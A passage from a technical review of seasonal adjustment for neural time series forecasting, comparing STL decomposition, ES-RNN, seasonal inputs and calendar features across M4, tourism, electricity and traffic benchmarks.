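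Bandara and colleagues tried this design in the M4 competition, training an LSTM on what was left after fitting exponential smoothing and TBATS, and their entry performed poorly. In their 2019 paper, they explained the result by comparing two-stage pipelines with boosting, in which each new model fits the errors of the previous ones, usually starting from weak models. STL is weak in this sense because it describes the seasonality and leaves the growth for the network to learn, whereas TBATS is a strong forecaster that leaves little to learn. They concluded that how well the first stage prepares the data for the network matters more than how accurately it forecasts on its own. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a single competition entry, with no test that changed only the first stage.

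### Fitting the smoothing and the network together

Slawek Smyl, a forecaster at Uber, won the M4 competition with a model called ES-RNN, for exponential smoothing and recurrent neural network. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes it in full. For monthly data, two formulas track a level $l_t$ and a seasonal factor $s_t$:

$$l_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+12} = \beta\,\frac{y_t}{l_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t$$

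The smoothing coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how quickly the level and the season respond to new data. Ordinary exponential smoothing often includes a linear trend as well, but Smyl left it out and gave the trend to the network. For an input window that ends at time $t$, the model divides every value $y_i$ by the last level and by its own seasonal factor, and takes the logarithm:

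$$x_i = \log\frac{y_i}{l_t\,s_i}$$

The forecast for $k$ steps ahead reverses this, with $\text{NN}(x)_k$ as the network's output for that step:

$$\hat{y}_{t+k} = \exp\!\big(\text{NN}(x)_k\big)\; l_t\; s_{t+k}$$

The arithmetic resembles the first design, with a level in place of STL's trend value and a factor in place of its seasonal component. The model differs in how it gets its coefficients. Suppose that for the toy shop $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the level in the fourth November is 172, and the factor for that December is 1.45. December's sales of 262.5, divided by 1.45, give 181.0, so the new level is 0.3 × 181.0 + 0.7 × 172, or 174.7. Sales were 1.50 times this level, so the factor for the next December rises from 1.45 to 1.46. In the fifth October, with a level of 195 and a network output of 0.025, the model forecasts 195 × 1.46 × 1.025 for December, or about 292, compared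 with actual sales of 300.

Training reduces this error by adjusting every parameter that contributed to it, including the network's weights and $\beta$. It raises $\beta$ because a seasonal factor that adapted faster would have given a closer forecast. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor would have been 1.476 and the forecast 295. Each monthly series has fourteen parameters of its own, the two smoothing coefficients and twelve starting seasonal factors. The 48,000 monthly series in M4 have 672,000 such parameters, which gradient descent fits together with the LSTM weights that the series share.

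ES-RNN therefore differs from a two-stage pipeline, in which the decomposition is finished before training starts and a poor forecast cannot change it. ES-RNN recomputes the levels and factors on every pass through the data, so the network's training examples change as the smoothing improves. Models descended from ES-RNN do not always do this. *A Statistics and Deep Learning Hybrid Method for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Mathonsi and van Zyl, 2021) extends ES-RNN to several related variables but optimises the smoothing and the LSTM one after the other, which makes the smoothing a separate first stage again.

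Smyl objected to running STL first because the decomposition is likely to be worst near the end of the series, where the forecast depends on it most. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) also wrote in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that the statistical criteria STL meets only partly match the goal of giving a network good inputs. The smoothing formulas avoid much of the first problem because they compute every level the same way, from current and past observations. On data from the earlier M3 competition, Smyl's networks beat the classical methods on yearly series but not on monthly ones, for which he had used STL. He concluded that STL "did not work well", but the comparison is weak evidence because monthly and yearly series differ in many other ways.

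Joint fitting can still estimate the season badly. ES-RNN was less accurate on daily and weekly data, and Smyl later found that the smoothing coefficients were still changing when training ended. Tripling their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, raised accuracy there to that of the best benchmarks. The model also handles at most two seasonal patterns, and a yearly pattern in hourly data would need more than 8,700 starting factors per series. The original program was slow because it trained on one series at a time. Redd, Khin and Marini (2019), in *Fast ES-RNN*, rewrote it to process many series at once on a graphics processor and cut the training time on quarterly data by a factor of 322.

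### The M4 result

M4 entrants forecast 100,000 series, from yearly to hourly, and the organisers scored the forecasts on data they had held back. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) report in *The M4 competition* that Smyl's sMAPE was 9.4 percent lower than that of the benchmark, Comb, which averages three simple exponential smoothing methods. All six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than Comb, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*.

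The organisers ranked entries by OWA, which divides a method's sMAPE and MASE by those of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast and averages the two ratios; lower scores are better. ES-RNN scored 0.821 and the runner-up, a weighted combination of mostly statistical methods, scored 0.838. *N-BEATS* (2019), a neural network without a statistical first stage, reached 0.795 on the same data within a year, though the held-back values were public by then. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compared ES-RNN's published forecasts with simple, statistical and neural methods, and ES-RNN still had the lowest OWA on one group of M4 series.

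It is unclear how much of the margin came from the joint treatment of the season. Smyl's paper includes no version of the same LSTM with STL in place of the smoothing formulas. The winning entry also averaged the forecasts of many separately trained networks and penalised abrupt changes in the level. Smyl thought it might not have won without the penalty. Based on the errors that Redd and colleagues list, ES-RNN's gain over the benchmark was largest on yearly series, which have no season to remove. It was 11.3 percent there, compared with 9.7 percent on monthly series and 4.9 percent on quarterly series.

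## Are recurrent networks more accurate when the season is removed first?

Removing the season first is based on the assumption that the network would handle it worse on its own. Researchers first tested this assumption on feed-forward networks, which forecast from a window of past values in one pass and keep no memory between steps.

### Early tests on feed-forward networks

Nelson et al. (1999), in *Time series forecasting using neural networks*, used the 68 monthly series of the M-competition, a forecasting contest with results published in 1982. They compared networks trained on the raw series with networks trained on deseasonalised data from an earlier study by Hill and colleagues. On the seasonal series, the networks trained on deseasonalised data were significantly more accurate. Nelson et al. argued that a network can learn the trend and cycle better when it doesn't also have to learn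 the season. Learning the season also requires a longer input window, and therefore more weights, which makes overfitting easier.

Other studies had similar results. The best model in Chu and Zhang's (2003) study of aggregate retail sales was a network built on deseasonalised data. Zhang and Qi used simulated and real series and also varied how they treated the trend. Detrending or deseasonalising alone could greatly reduce errors, and doing both worked best.

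Curry objected in 2007 that a network can only learn a season that its inputs contain. A network that forecasts December from the previous six months has no direct information about the December before, so it may do badly on raw data. Poorly chosen inputs could therefore explain Zhang and Qi's result. In the same year, Crone and Dhawan showed that networks could model monthly seasons robustly from past values alone if they received enough of them.

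### A season that never changes

Kourentzes and Crone argued that both sides had overlooked the difference between deterministic and stochastic seasons. A season is deterministic if each month differs from the level by the same amount every year. It is stochastic if the pattern changes over time, so that a shock to one December carries over into later ones. All their simulated series had deterministic seasons, and they compared seven networks that received the season in different ways. One got the raw values from one and twelve months earlier. Five each got a different description of the calendar: eleven on/off inputs, twelve on/off inputs, the month's number, a sine and a cosine, or a seasonal index. The seventh trained on seasonal differences, the changes from the same month a year earlier.

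The last version removes the season before training, and it came last. The arithmetic explains why. If each observation is a fixed level plus a fixed monthly amount plus random noise $z_t$, then

$$y_t - y_{t-12} = z_t - z_{t-12}$$

Subtracting the same month of the previous year cancels the level and the season but combines the noise of two months, so the standard deviation of the noise is 41 percent larger than for a single month. The network had no other inputs, so it could do little better than repeat last year's figure, including its noise.

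On the noisiest series with the Christmas peak, the mean absolute error on the test block was 9.62 for the differenced network, 8.77 for the network with raw past values and 7.39 for the one with a seasonal index. The noise had a standard deviation of 10, so even a forecaster who knew the true pattern would expect an average error of about 8. The noise in this test block happened to be slightly lower than expected.

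The ranking was similar on real data. Kourentzes and Crone used 60 monthly transport series that had passed two statistical tests for a deterministic season. The seasonal-index network had a test sMAPE of 16.70 percent, compared with 17.64 for exponential smoothing, 20.10 for the network with raw past values and 20.69 for the one with differenced values.

They concluded that forecasters should not deseasonalise a series whose season is deterministic. Their experiment supports that advice for seasonal differencing, but much less for STL. Seasonal differencing subtracts the previous December from each December, and adding it back would raise the forecast error by about 41 percent. The simulated training blocks covered about thirteen years, so a "periodic" STL would subtract the average of thirteen Decembers. That average is much less noisy than a single December, so subtracting it and adding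 it back would raise the error by about 4 percent. The winning network's seasonal index is an average of the same kind.

### Recurrent networks with and without STL

Hewamalage and colleagues ran a much larger test in their 2019 study of recurrent networks, this time with STL itself. They combined three kinds of recurrent unit (the LSTM and two simpler ones), four ways of arranging the units, and three optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights during training. This gave 36 networks, all global models. They trained each with and without STL on five collections of series. On the sixth, M4, they ran all 36 with STL but only a few of the best without it.

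Four collections are monthly: 72 series from the CIF 2016 competition (48 artificial, the rest from banking), 1,428 from M3, 48,000 from M4, and 366 on tourism. The other two are daily. NN5 contains withdrawals from 111 British cash machines, and the Wikipedia collection contains visits to 997 articles. STL used the "periodic" setting on every series, seasonal or not. An automatic search of 50 trials chose each network's settings. The final forecast was the median of ten training runs with different random starting weights, so lucky starting weights are unlikely to explain a large difference in accuracy.

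The table shows the mean sMAPE for stacked LSTM layers trained with COCOB, an optimiser that sets its own learning rate. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend this combination. The table also includes three simpler methods that received the data with the season still in it. One is a global linear regression that uses as many past values as the network's window holds. The other two, ETS (automatic exponential smoothing) and ARIMA, were fitted to each series separately.

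| Collection | LSTM with STL | LSTM without STL | Linear regression | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIF | 10.40 | 15.27 | 12.89 | 11.88 | 11.70 |
| M3 | 14.44 | 17.97 | 14.36 | 14.14 | 14.25 |
| M4 | 14.13 | 17.71 | 13.75 | 13.53 | 13.08 |
| Tourism | 21.12 | 25.24 | 21.10 | 19.02 | 19.74 |
| NN5 | 21.61 | 26.28 | 22.41 | 21.57 | 25.91 |
| Wikipedia | 47.14 | 45.90 | 47.47 | 53.50 | 47.96 |

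With STL, this LSTM's error was 32 percent lower on CIF and 16 to 20 percent lower on M3, M4, Tourism and NN5, but 3 percent higher on Wikipedia.

In the monthly collections, all 36 networks were more accurate with STL on CIF and M3, and 34 were more accurate with it on Tourism. The p-values for these three collections are below one in a billion, but the 36 networks forecast the same series over the same months. The p-values therefore show how consistent the results are across networks, and are a poor guide to whether STL would help on another collection.

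The results were different on the daily data, where Hewamalage and colleagues added nine networks with a longer input window, for a total of 45. On NN5, 25 of the 45 were more accurate without STL, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.911). On Wikipedia, 33 were more accurate without it, and the difference was significant (p = 0.028).

The recommended LSTM also exaggerates the gap, because COCOB suited it badly on raw data. Comparing the best network with STL against the best without it shrinks the gap from 3.5 points to 1.2 on M3 (14.11 with STL, 15.26 without), from 4.1 to 1.2 on Tourism, and from 4.7 to 0.6 on NN5. A gap of 3 points remains only on CIF. Choosing the best networks by their test error makes both sides look better than they should, but equally so. On Tourism, training the stacked LSTM with the Adam optimiser instead of COCOB is enough to reverse the ranking,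 with an error of 22.28 with STL and 21.73 without.

### Why the daily data behaved differently

Hewamalage and colleagues attribute the Wikipedia result to weak seasonality, because the series have hardly any season to remove by the strength measure $F_S$. This doesn't explain the NN5 result, because those series have strong seasons. Almost all the NN5 series share the same weekly pattern, and they start and end on the same dates. The tourism series also have strong seasons, but each has its own pattern, length and dates. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks can learn the season themselves when the series share a pattern and cover the same period, and that otherwise the forecaster should deseasonalise.

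This makes sense for a global model. If all cash machines are busy on Fridays, the network can learn the same weekly pattern from every series. But if one resort fills up in July and another in January, the network has to infer from the input window which seasonal pattern the resort follows.

However, NN5 also contains more seasonal cycles than the monthly collections. Its 735 days cover 105 weeks, while no series in CIF or M3 is longer than eleven years, so each NN5 series has about ten times as many cycles. Six collections are too few to tell whether the shared pattern or the number of cycles mattered more. A test could settle this by shifting the NN5 series against one another so that their weeks no longer line up, or by cutting them to ten weeks.

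The length of the input window also mattered. The stacked networks first received nine days of NN5 data, just over one weekly cycle, and then 70 days. With STL, the error of the LSTM in the table barely changed, from 21.61 to 21.54. Without STL it fell from 26.28 to 22.66, which closed three quarters of the gap between the two. All nine stacked networks trained without STL improved with the longer window. This supports Curry's objection, since much of the apparent inability to learn the season came from a window that held only one example of it.

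Hewamalage and colleagues did not try the longer window on the monthly collections, but their linear regression results suggest it might reduce the error. The regression's error on Tourism was 31.29 with ten past values, which is less than a full year, and 21.10 with as many values as the network's window.

### The normalisation changed too

The comparison has a more serious weakness. In the runs with STL, the forecaster subtracts a trend value from each pair of windows, as in the toy shop's pipeline. Without STL there is no trend value, so Hewamalage and colleagues divided each series by its mean and took logarithms instead. The runs with STL therefore differ from the others in two ways, because their windows have had both the season and the local trend removed.

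Dividing by the mean and taking logarithms does not solve the toy shop's problem with growth, because the fifth December is still higher than any value in the training data. A network trained on the raw series could therefore forecast that month badly even if it had learned the December peak perfectly.

Several results suggest that this second difference matters. Zhang and Qi had already found that detrending alone greatly reduced errors. The gap between models with and without STL is most consistent on the monthly collections, many of which cover years of growth, and least consistent on the daily ones, which cover two years or less.

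The best clue comes from the linear regression, which received mean-scaled data with the season left in and no local detrending. Its error on M3 was 14.36, compared with 17.97 for the LSTM without STL. On M3, M4 and Tourism it was even slightly more accurate than the LSTM with STL. The raw windows therefore contained enough information to forecast the season about as well as the STL pipeline did, and a single linear rule for all series could use it. A linear rule can also continue growth beyond the range of its training data, which an LSTM struggles to do. Linearity is not the only difference between the two models, because the regression forecasts one step at a time and feeds each forecast back in as an input.

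Some of the networks trained on raw data failed for reasons that had little to do with the season. On Tourism, four of the 36 had an sMAPE of 199.97, almost the maximum of 200. All four combined the gated recurrent unit, a simplified relative of the LSTM, with the Adagrad optimiser. A network that had only failed to learn the season would still have got the level roughly right. These four never learned to forecast, but the comparison still counts them against the raw data.

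The gap in the table therefore estimates the benefit of the whole STL preparation, including the local detrending. The benefit of removing the season alone is probably smaller, but it cannot be calculated from these runs. A cleaner test would normalise every window the same way on both sides of the comparison. This is possible without STL, for example by subtracting each window's own mean, as LSTM-MSNet does.

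### Did the networks beat simpler methods?

Hewamalage and colleagues tested every network against ETS and ARIMA. On CIF, M3, M4 and Tourism, no network was significantly more accurate than either, with or without STL. On NN5, some networks beat ARIMA, but none beat ETS. Wikipedia was the only dataset where any network significantly beat both, and nearly all of those that did were trained without STL.

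On monthly data, STL mostly brought the networks up to the level of methods that needed no separate decomposition. Mean errors partly understate the networks' accuracy, because a few series with very large errors dominate the mean. On Tourism, the best networks had a lower median sMAPE than both methods. On CIF, the best network's mean error was 10.23, against 11.70 for ARIMA, but with 72 series the difference was not significant.

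The networks also took far longer to run. The best one on NN5 took 14.3 hours, including the search for settings, while ETS took 53 seconds. All the data preparation, including STL, took 42 seconds of the 14.3 hours, so STL's running time is no reason to avoid it.

### Does STL harm machine learning?

In 2021, Ouyang and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that STL improves statistical forecasts and harms machine-learning ones. They used 332 monthly industry series from M3, trained on 84 months of each and forecast 1, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months ahead. They tested three statistical methods, five machine-learning methods such as support vector regression and random forests, and two neural networks that combine LSTM units with convolutional layers, which scan a series for short patterns.

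However, Ouyang and colleagues tested each series for a season before training their machine-learning methods. If they found one, they removed it with either STL or classical decomposition, which estimates the trend with a moving average, divides it out and averages what remains for each calendar month. They then took differences between neighbouring months to remove the trend, and standardised the result. The study therefore compares two ways of deseasonalising, and none of its machine-learning methods was trained on raw seasonal data.

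The classical decomposition is multiplicative, whereas STL is additive, and Ouyang and colleagues do not list taking logarithms as a step before STL. This puts STL at a disadvantage on industry series whose swings grow with their level.

The table gives the OWA, the M4 organisers' measure, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
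| Support vector regression, classical | 0.936 | 0.914 | 1.011 | 1.107 | 1.178 |
| Support vector regression, STL | 1.090 | 1.125 | 1.015 | 1.251 | 1.172 |
| Random forest, classical | 0.980 | 0.974 | 1.067 | 1.153 | 1.210 |
| Random forest, STL | 1.145 | 1.195 | 1.079 | 1.321 | 1.205 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.002 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.894 |

The STL versions are clearly worse at 1, 6 and 18 months, but the difference nearly disappears at 12 and 24 months. STL also makes the other three machine-learning methods 5 to 21 percent worse at 1, 6 and 18 months, but changes their results by less than 3 percent at 12 and 24 months.

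There is no obvious reason for a worse decomposition to stop being worse at exactly whole years, but a mistake in reseasonalising would produce this pattern. Suppose a program forecasts $H$ months and adds back the last $H$ seasonal values instead of those for the right calendar months. With a horizon of 12 or 24, these are the same values. With a horizon of 6, every month receives the seasonal value from half a year away. If the toy shop's manager did this at the end of October for a two-month forecast, November and December would get the seasonal values of September and October, and the forecast would miss the Christmas peak. Ouyang and colleagues do not comment on the pattern, and nothing in the paper confirms this explanation, but until someone rules it out, the results are weak evidence that STL itself does harm.

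The paper's text reports average losses of 1.1 to 3.3 percent, but the errors in its table imply losses of 5 to 10 percent.

The paper reports one set of errors for each of its two neural networks, and none for a version with STL. Both networks were less accurate at every horizon than the seasonal naive forecast, which copies last year's figures. At six months, the convolutional LSTM stack had an OWA of 1.108, compared with 0.842 for the seasonal naive forecast. The stack had two LSTM layers of 128 units each. The second layer alone had about 130,000 weights, while a series of 84 months yields fewer than 84 training examples.

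The evidence on statistical methods is better, because their ordinary versions were run on data that still contained the season. STL improved the average OWA of the Theta method, a simple forecaster close to exponential smoothing with a drift, by 5 percent. The gains for ARIMA and ETS were 1.5 and 0.9 percent. An earlier test on 2,977 monthly and quarterly series, freerangestats.info's *Does seasonally adjusting first help forecasting?* (2017), found a similarly small benefit for ARIMA, whose average MASE fell from 0.993 to 0.976, and none for ETS. Accuracy on individual series often changed a great deal in either direction, so the choice can still matter for a single series.

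### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent controlled studies have focused more on data preparation in general than on STL with recurrent networks. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz, 2026) compares eleven forecasting models on about 29,000 M4 series, running each model with sixteen preparation pipelines. Each pipeline uses a different combination of four optional steps: a transformation that evens out the size of the swings, seasonal differencing, ordinary differencing and scaling. The models range from ETS and linear regression to recent neural networks, but include no LSTM.

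When every series went through the same pipeline, models with built-in preparation did best, such as PatchTST, which normalises each window and later restores its level and scale. Simpler models depended much more on the pipeline. Applying all the steps to every series made errors extremely large for several models, because seasonal differencing adds noise to series that have no season, and reversing the transformation then magnifies the errors exponentially. When Padilha and colleagues chose the pipeline separately for each series, errors fell by about 27 to 87 percent depending on the model, and models without built-in preparation gained most. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a forecaster has to choose the pipeline before the outcome is known.

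In the 2019 results, STL was applied to every series, whether or not it was seasonal. A "periodic" STL changes a non-seasonal series much less than seasonal differencing does, because the average it subtracts is close to zero. That may be why it reduced the networks' accuracy so little on the Wikipedia data.

Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, included STL among ten preparation methods they tested on eighteen kinds of simulated weekly series, each 220 weeks long. They applied the methods before forecasting with four statistical models and gradient boosting, a machine-learning model that adds up many small decision trees. STL lowered the mean MASE from 1.984 to 1.764, the largest average improvement of any method, but the improvement narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.068).

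The improvement came from removing the trend. To undo the STL step, Malla and Hu extend the final slope of the trend into the future, so their experiment tests STL mainly as a way of detrending. On series with a fixed trend, STL cut the error from 2.79 to 1.87. On series with a season and no trend, the error was 3.32 without STL and 3.39 with it. Seasonal differencing cut the error on those series to 0.94, although it did poorly in Kourentzes and Crone's experiment. The results differ because the two experiments compared differencing with different alternatives. Malla and Hu's models had no seasonal terms and looked back at most 12 weeks on a 52-week cycle, so copying last year's value was far better than ignoring the season. Kourentzes and Crone compared differencing with networks that had an accurate description of the season.

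*StoxLSTM* (2025) reports that an LSTM-based model becomes less accurate when only its decomposition step is removed. However, that step is a layer inside the network, and the experiment does not test STL. The 2019 comparison therefore remains the most direct evidence on STL and LSTMs, although it does not separate seasonal effects from trend effects.

Malla and Hu also compared ways of choosing a preparation method. They measured regret, the gap between the error of the chosen method and that of the best one for the series. Picking the method that did best on held-out data roughly halved the regret of any fixed rule, such as always detrending or never transforming, and also beat choosing by statistical tests for the type of trend. Someone unsure whether to run STL before an LSTM can likewise train the LSTM with and without it, using the same window length and normalisation, and compare the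 two on a validation block.

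## When is it better to give the network the season as an input than to remove it?

A forecaster who doubts that removing the season with STL will help can leave it in the series and give the network seasonal inputs instead. In their LSTM-MSNet study, Bandara and colleagues used the same LSTM to compare removing the season, supplying it as an input, and leaving the network to find it in the raw series. Removing it gave the lowest mean error on a mixed collection of competition series. Seasonal inputs were usually better on household electricity and road traffic data, where all the series cover the same dates.

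### Three treatments on four datasets

All the series have a daily and a weekly season, and the hourly household series also have a yearly one.

| Dataset | Series | Observations per series | Weekly cycles | Horizon | Input window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, hourly | 414 | 700 | 4 | 48 hours | 60 hours |
| Households, half-hourly | 300 | 4,704 | 14 | 48 hours | 60 hours |
| Households, hourly | 300 | 17,600 | 105 | 24 hours | 30 hours |
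| Traffic, hourly | 963 | 700 | 4 | 24 hours | 30 hours |

The household data are electricity readings from Australian homes, taken every half hour for three months in one version and every hour for two years in the other. The traffic data record how heavily cars occupy freeway lanes around San Francisco.

Bandara and colleagues estimated the seasonal components with MSTL, STR, TBATS and Prophet. They ran MSTL twice, once with the "periodic" setting and once with a seasonal window of 7. They tested removing each set of components from the series and giving it to the network as input. Two other versions used Fourier terms (sines and cosines of time) instead of the components. The baseline had no seasonal adjustment or seasonal inputs.

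The table gives the mean sMAPE as a fraction, so 0.1427 means 14.27 percent. The MSTL rows use the "periodic" setting.

| Treatment of the season | M4 | Households, half-hourly | Households, hourly | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in, no extra inputs | 0.1427 | 0.1561 | 0.2685 | 0.0193 |
| Removed with MSTL | 0.1069 | 0.1587 | 0.3480 | 0.0232 |
| Removed with Prophet | 0.1131 | 0.1478 | 0.2749 | 0.0219 |
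| Removed with TBATS | 0.1241 | 0.3092 | 0.3414 | 0.0789 |
| MSTL components as inputs | 0.1275 | 0.1475 | 0.2638 | 0.0177 |
| TBATS components as inputs | 0.1368 | 0.1479 | 0.2665 | 0.0186 |
| One Fourier pair per season as inputs | 0.1387 | 0.1525 | 0.2590 | 0.0151 |

On M4, MSTL removal cut the baseline's error by 25 percent and MSTL inputs cut it by 11 percent. On traffic, MSTL removal raised the error by 20 percent and Fourier inputs lowered it by 22 percent. The traffic sMAPE values are tiny because lane occupancy is a fraction of 1 and Bandara and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Mean MASE doesn't have this problem and gives the same ranking, with 0.610 for the Fourier inputs, 0.785 for the baseline and 0.953 for MSTL removal. On every dataset, the better of MSTL removal and Fourier inputs stayed the same when either of two simpler recurrent units replaced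 the LSTM.

When the decomposition is poor, it is safer to give the network the components as inputs than to remove them, as the TBATS rows show. Removing the TBATS components doubled the baseline's error on the half-hourly household data and quadrupled it on traffic. Using the same components as inputs slightly lowered the error on both, since the network can learn to give a poor input little weight. Poor inputs can still do some harm. MSTL components estimated with a seasonal window of 7 raised the traffic error from 0.0193 to 0.0213 when used as inputs.

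A poor estimate probably also explains the worst MSTL result, 0.3480 on the hourly household data. These series are just over two years long, so MSTL estimated each hour of the yearly season from about two observations. Prophet fits a smooth curve to the yearly season, and removing the seasons with Prophet gave a result within 3 percent of the baseline. On the half-hourly data, which are too short for a yearly season, removing the seasons with MSTL was only 2 percent worse than the baseline.

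On M4, the baseline has a lower median sMAPE than MSTL removal, 0.0569 against 0.0652, so much of removal's advantage in mean error comes from series that the baseline forecasts badly. However, the gain is not confined to a few difficult series. Removal has a lower median MASE than the baseline, 0.634 against 0.724. Bandara and colleagues also ranked eighteen methods by sMAPE on each series, and the baseline had the worst average rank, while MSTL removal was near the top. FFORMA, the M4 runner-up, had the best average rank, and its median sMAPE of 0.0404 was lower than that of every LSTM.

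The comparison has two weaknesses. Removal and the input versions normalise their windows differently, so they differ in more than how they handle the season. The study also tests each series on only one forecast period, which for traffic is the same 24 hours on all 963 lanes. Another day might have given a different ranking, even though many of the p-values are below $10^{-100}$.

### Similar series or long series?

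Bandara and colleagues explain the results by how similar the series in each dataset are. They plotted the seasonal components and found much more variation in M4, whose series come from many sources and start on different dates. The household and traffic series have similar seasonal shapes and cover the same dates, so one set of weights can learn the shared pattern, as with the cash machines. On M4, the network must work out which pattern a series follows from 60 hours of data, unless the season is removed beforehand.

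They also thought that length probably matters, because a long series may contain enough cycles for the network to learn the season directly, but they did not analyse this. Their datasets allow a partial test. The M4 and traffic series are both 700 hours long, or about four weeks, so if length were decisive, removing the season should have had similar effects on both. Instead, it helped on M4 and hurt on traffic, which fits the similarity explanation. The earlier comparison of monthly and daily collections could not separate length from similarity, because the cash-machine series had both more cycles and a shared pattern.

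M4 and traffic also differ in other ways. The traffic network had more than twice as many series to learn from, and the M4 forecasts reached twice as far ahead. The input window may matter too, because it is shorter than a week in all four datasets. LSTM-MSNet carries its memory from one window to the next, so it could retain information about the previous weekend, but it has to learn to do so. On the cash-machine data, a longer window closed most of the gap between raw and deseasonalised series, but Bandara and colleagues did not try one on M4.

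In *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020) simulated data so that they could vary similarity and length separately. In their seasonal experiments, each value depends on the value one cycle earlier. They compared a recurrent network trained on all the series with linear models fitted to one series at a time. The errors below are mean sMAPE in percent and are comparable only within a row.

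| Simulated series | Global recurrent network | Separate linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, short | 4.90 | 7.69 |
| Same rule, long | 14.03 | 13.49 |
| A different rule for each series | 22.15 | 21.65 |

The global network had a large advantage only when the series were both similar and short. Once each series was long enough to train its own model, pooling no longer helped. When every series followed its own rule, the network was only 2 percent behind the separate models. However, these rules differ in how strongly the past affects the present, whereas the M4 series also have different seasonal shapes. None of the simulations included deseasonalising.

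There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that series must be similar to share a single model. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a proof by Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) that, for any collection of series, some global model forecasts at least as well as a set of local ones. The proof does not show how to find that model, but it gives reason to consider the model's complexity rather than the similarity of the series. A global model can be made more complex with a longer input window, a non-linear form, or separate versions for different groups of series.

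Bandara and colleagues had already tried grouping in 2017. They described each series by eighteen features, such as the strength of its trend and season, grouped the series automatically by these features, and trained one LSTM on each group. This gave a lower mean sMAPE than a single LSTM trained on the whole collection. The features include how strong a season is but not when it peaks, so a resort that fills up in July could be grouped with one that fills up in January. This matters less when STL has already removed the season, as it had in this study.

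### Why clock and calendar inputs can replace STL

For a season of $s$ observations, the Fourier terms at time $t$ come in pairs, numbered by $k$:

$$\sin\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{s}\right), \quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{s}\right)$$

Any pattern that repeats exactly every $s$ observations is a constant plus a weighted sum of at most $s/2$ sine and cosine pairs. STL's "periodic" setting produces such a pattern, so a model that can choose the weights freely can reproduce it without STL. Twelve pairs are enough for any daily pattern in hourly data, and fewer pairs give a smoother curve.

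One sine and cosine pair per season can be enough for a neural network. With $k = 1$ and $s = 24$, the sine and cosine are 0 and 1 at midnight, 1 and 0 at six in the morning, 0 and −1 at noon, and −1 and 0 at six in the evening. Each hour has its own pair of values, as each month can in a yearly season, and the network's non-linear layers can map those values to any level of traffic. More pairs add inputs but no information about the time. This may be why a single pair per season had lower error than a number of pairs chosen by automatic search, with 0.0151 against 0.0179 on traffic and 0.2590 against 0.2672 on the hourly household data.

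Fourier terms also describe a long cycle with few coefficients. According to *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026), ten pairs model a yearly season in daily data with 20 coefficients, while a separate value for each day takes 365. Using more pairs raises the risk of fitting noise. The terms also work for periods that are not whole numbers, such as 365.25 days (*NeuralProphet*, 2021). Prophet and NeuralProphet add separate trend and seasonal components, and the seasonal shape cannot change over time. But a network that receives the Fourier pair together with recent data can let the effect of the hour depend on that data.

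These inputs help a global model only if the same value means the same time in every series. In LSTM-MSNet's formula, $t$ appears to be an observation's position in its series. If so, $t = 8$ could be eight in the morning in one M4 series and three in the afternoon in another. That would explain why the single Fourier pair lowered the M4 error by only 3 percent, while MSTL components, which describe each series' own pattern, lowered it by 11 percent. If the data include timestamps, a forecaster can avoid the problem by computing the terms from them.

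### Later evidence on calendar inputs

Later studies often use calendar inputs without testing them against deseasonalising. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) follows the advice from LSTM-MSNet, using STL to remove the season from some datasets and Fourier inputs for those with several seasons. Gołąbek, Senge and Neumann (2020), in *Demand Forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Neural Networks*, forecast online grocery orders for 100 products. They chose not to deseasonalise because their LSTM had calendar inputs and two full years of training data, but they did not test whether removing the season would have helped.

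*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer networks with and without calendar inputs on electricity, weather, traffic and solar data, using 96 past steps to forecast the next 96. Calendar inputs lowered the mean squared error (MSE) in 17 of the 20 comparisons, by up to 14 percent. Published comparisons often give these inputs to one network and not to its rivals, so some of the accuracy gain credited to a new design may come from the calendar inputs.

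Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?*, tested which calendar inputs matter. They built a small module that forecasts from timestamps and combined its forecasts with an existing model's. On hourly traffic data, with a 96-hour window and a 720-hour horizon, a linear model alone had an MSE of 0.643. Adding the hour of the day barely changed it (0.646), but adding both the hour and the day of the week lowered it to 0.512. A 96-hour window already shows the daily cycle but not the weekly one, so the day of the week was the missing information. The benefit of timestamps also shrank as the window grew.

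Some calendar inputs made forecasts worse. On ETTh1, which has two years of hourly electricity data, giving the model only the hour lowered the MSE from 0.480 to 0.464, but adding the weekday, month and season raised it to 0.581. Each calendar month occurs at most twice in those two years, so the model can easily learn one unusual month as a seasonal pattern.

The same study compares seasonal inputs with removing the season, although the removal does not use STL. *CycleNet* (2024) introduced a model that learns an average cycle for each series during training, subtracts it from the input window, forecasts the rest and adds the cycle back. Zeng and colleagues compared that model's published results with those of a linear model with calendar inputs. The table shows the average MSE over four horizons.

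| Dataset | Linear model alone | Cycle removed (CycleNet) | Linear model with calendar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.215 | 0.170 | 0.165 |
| Traffic | 0.623 | 0.486 | 0.480 |
| Weather | 0.273 | 0.255 | 0.251 |

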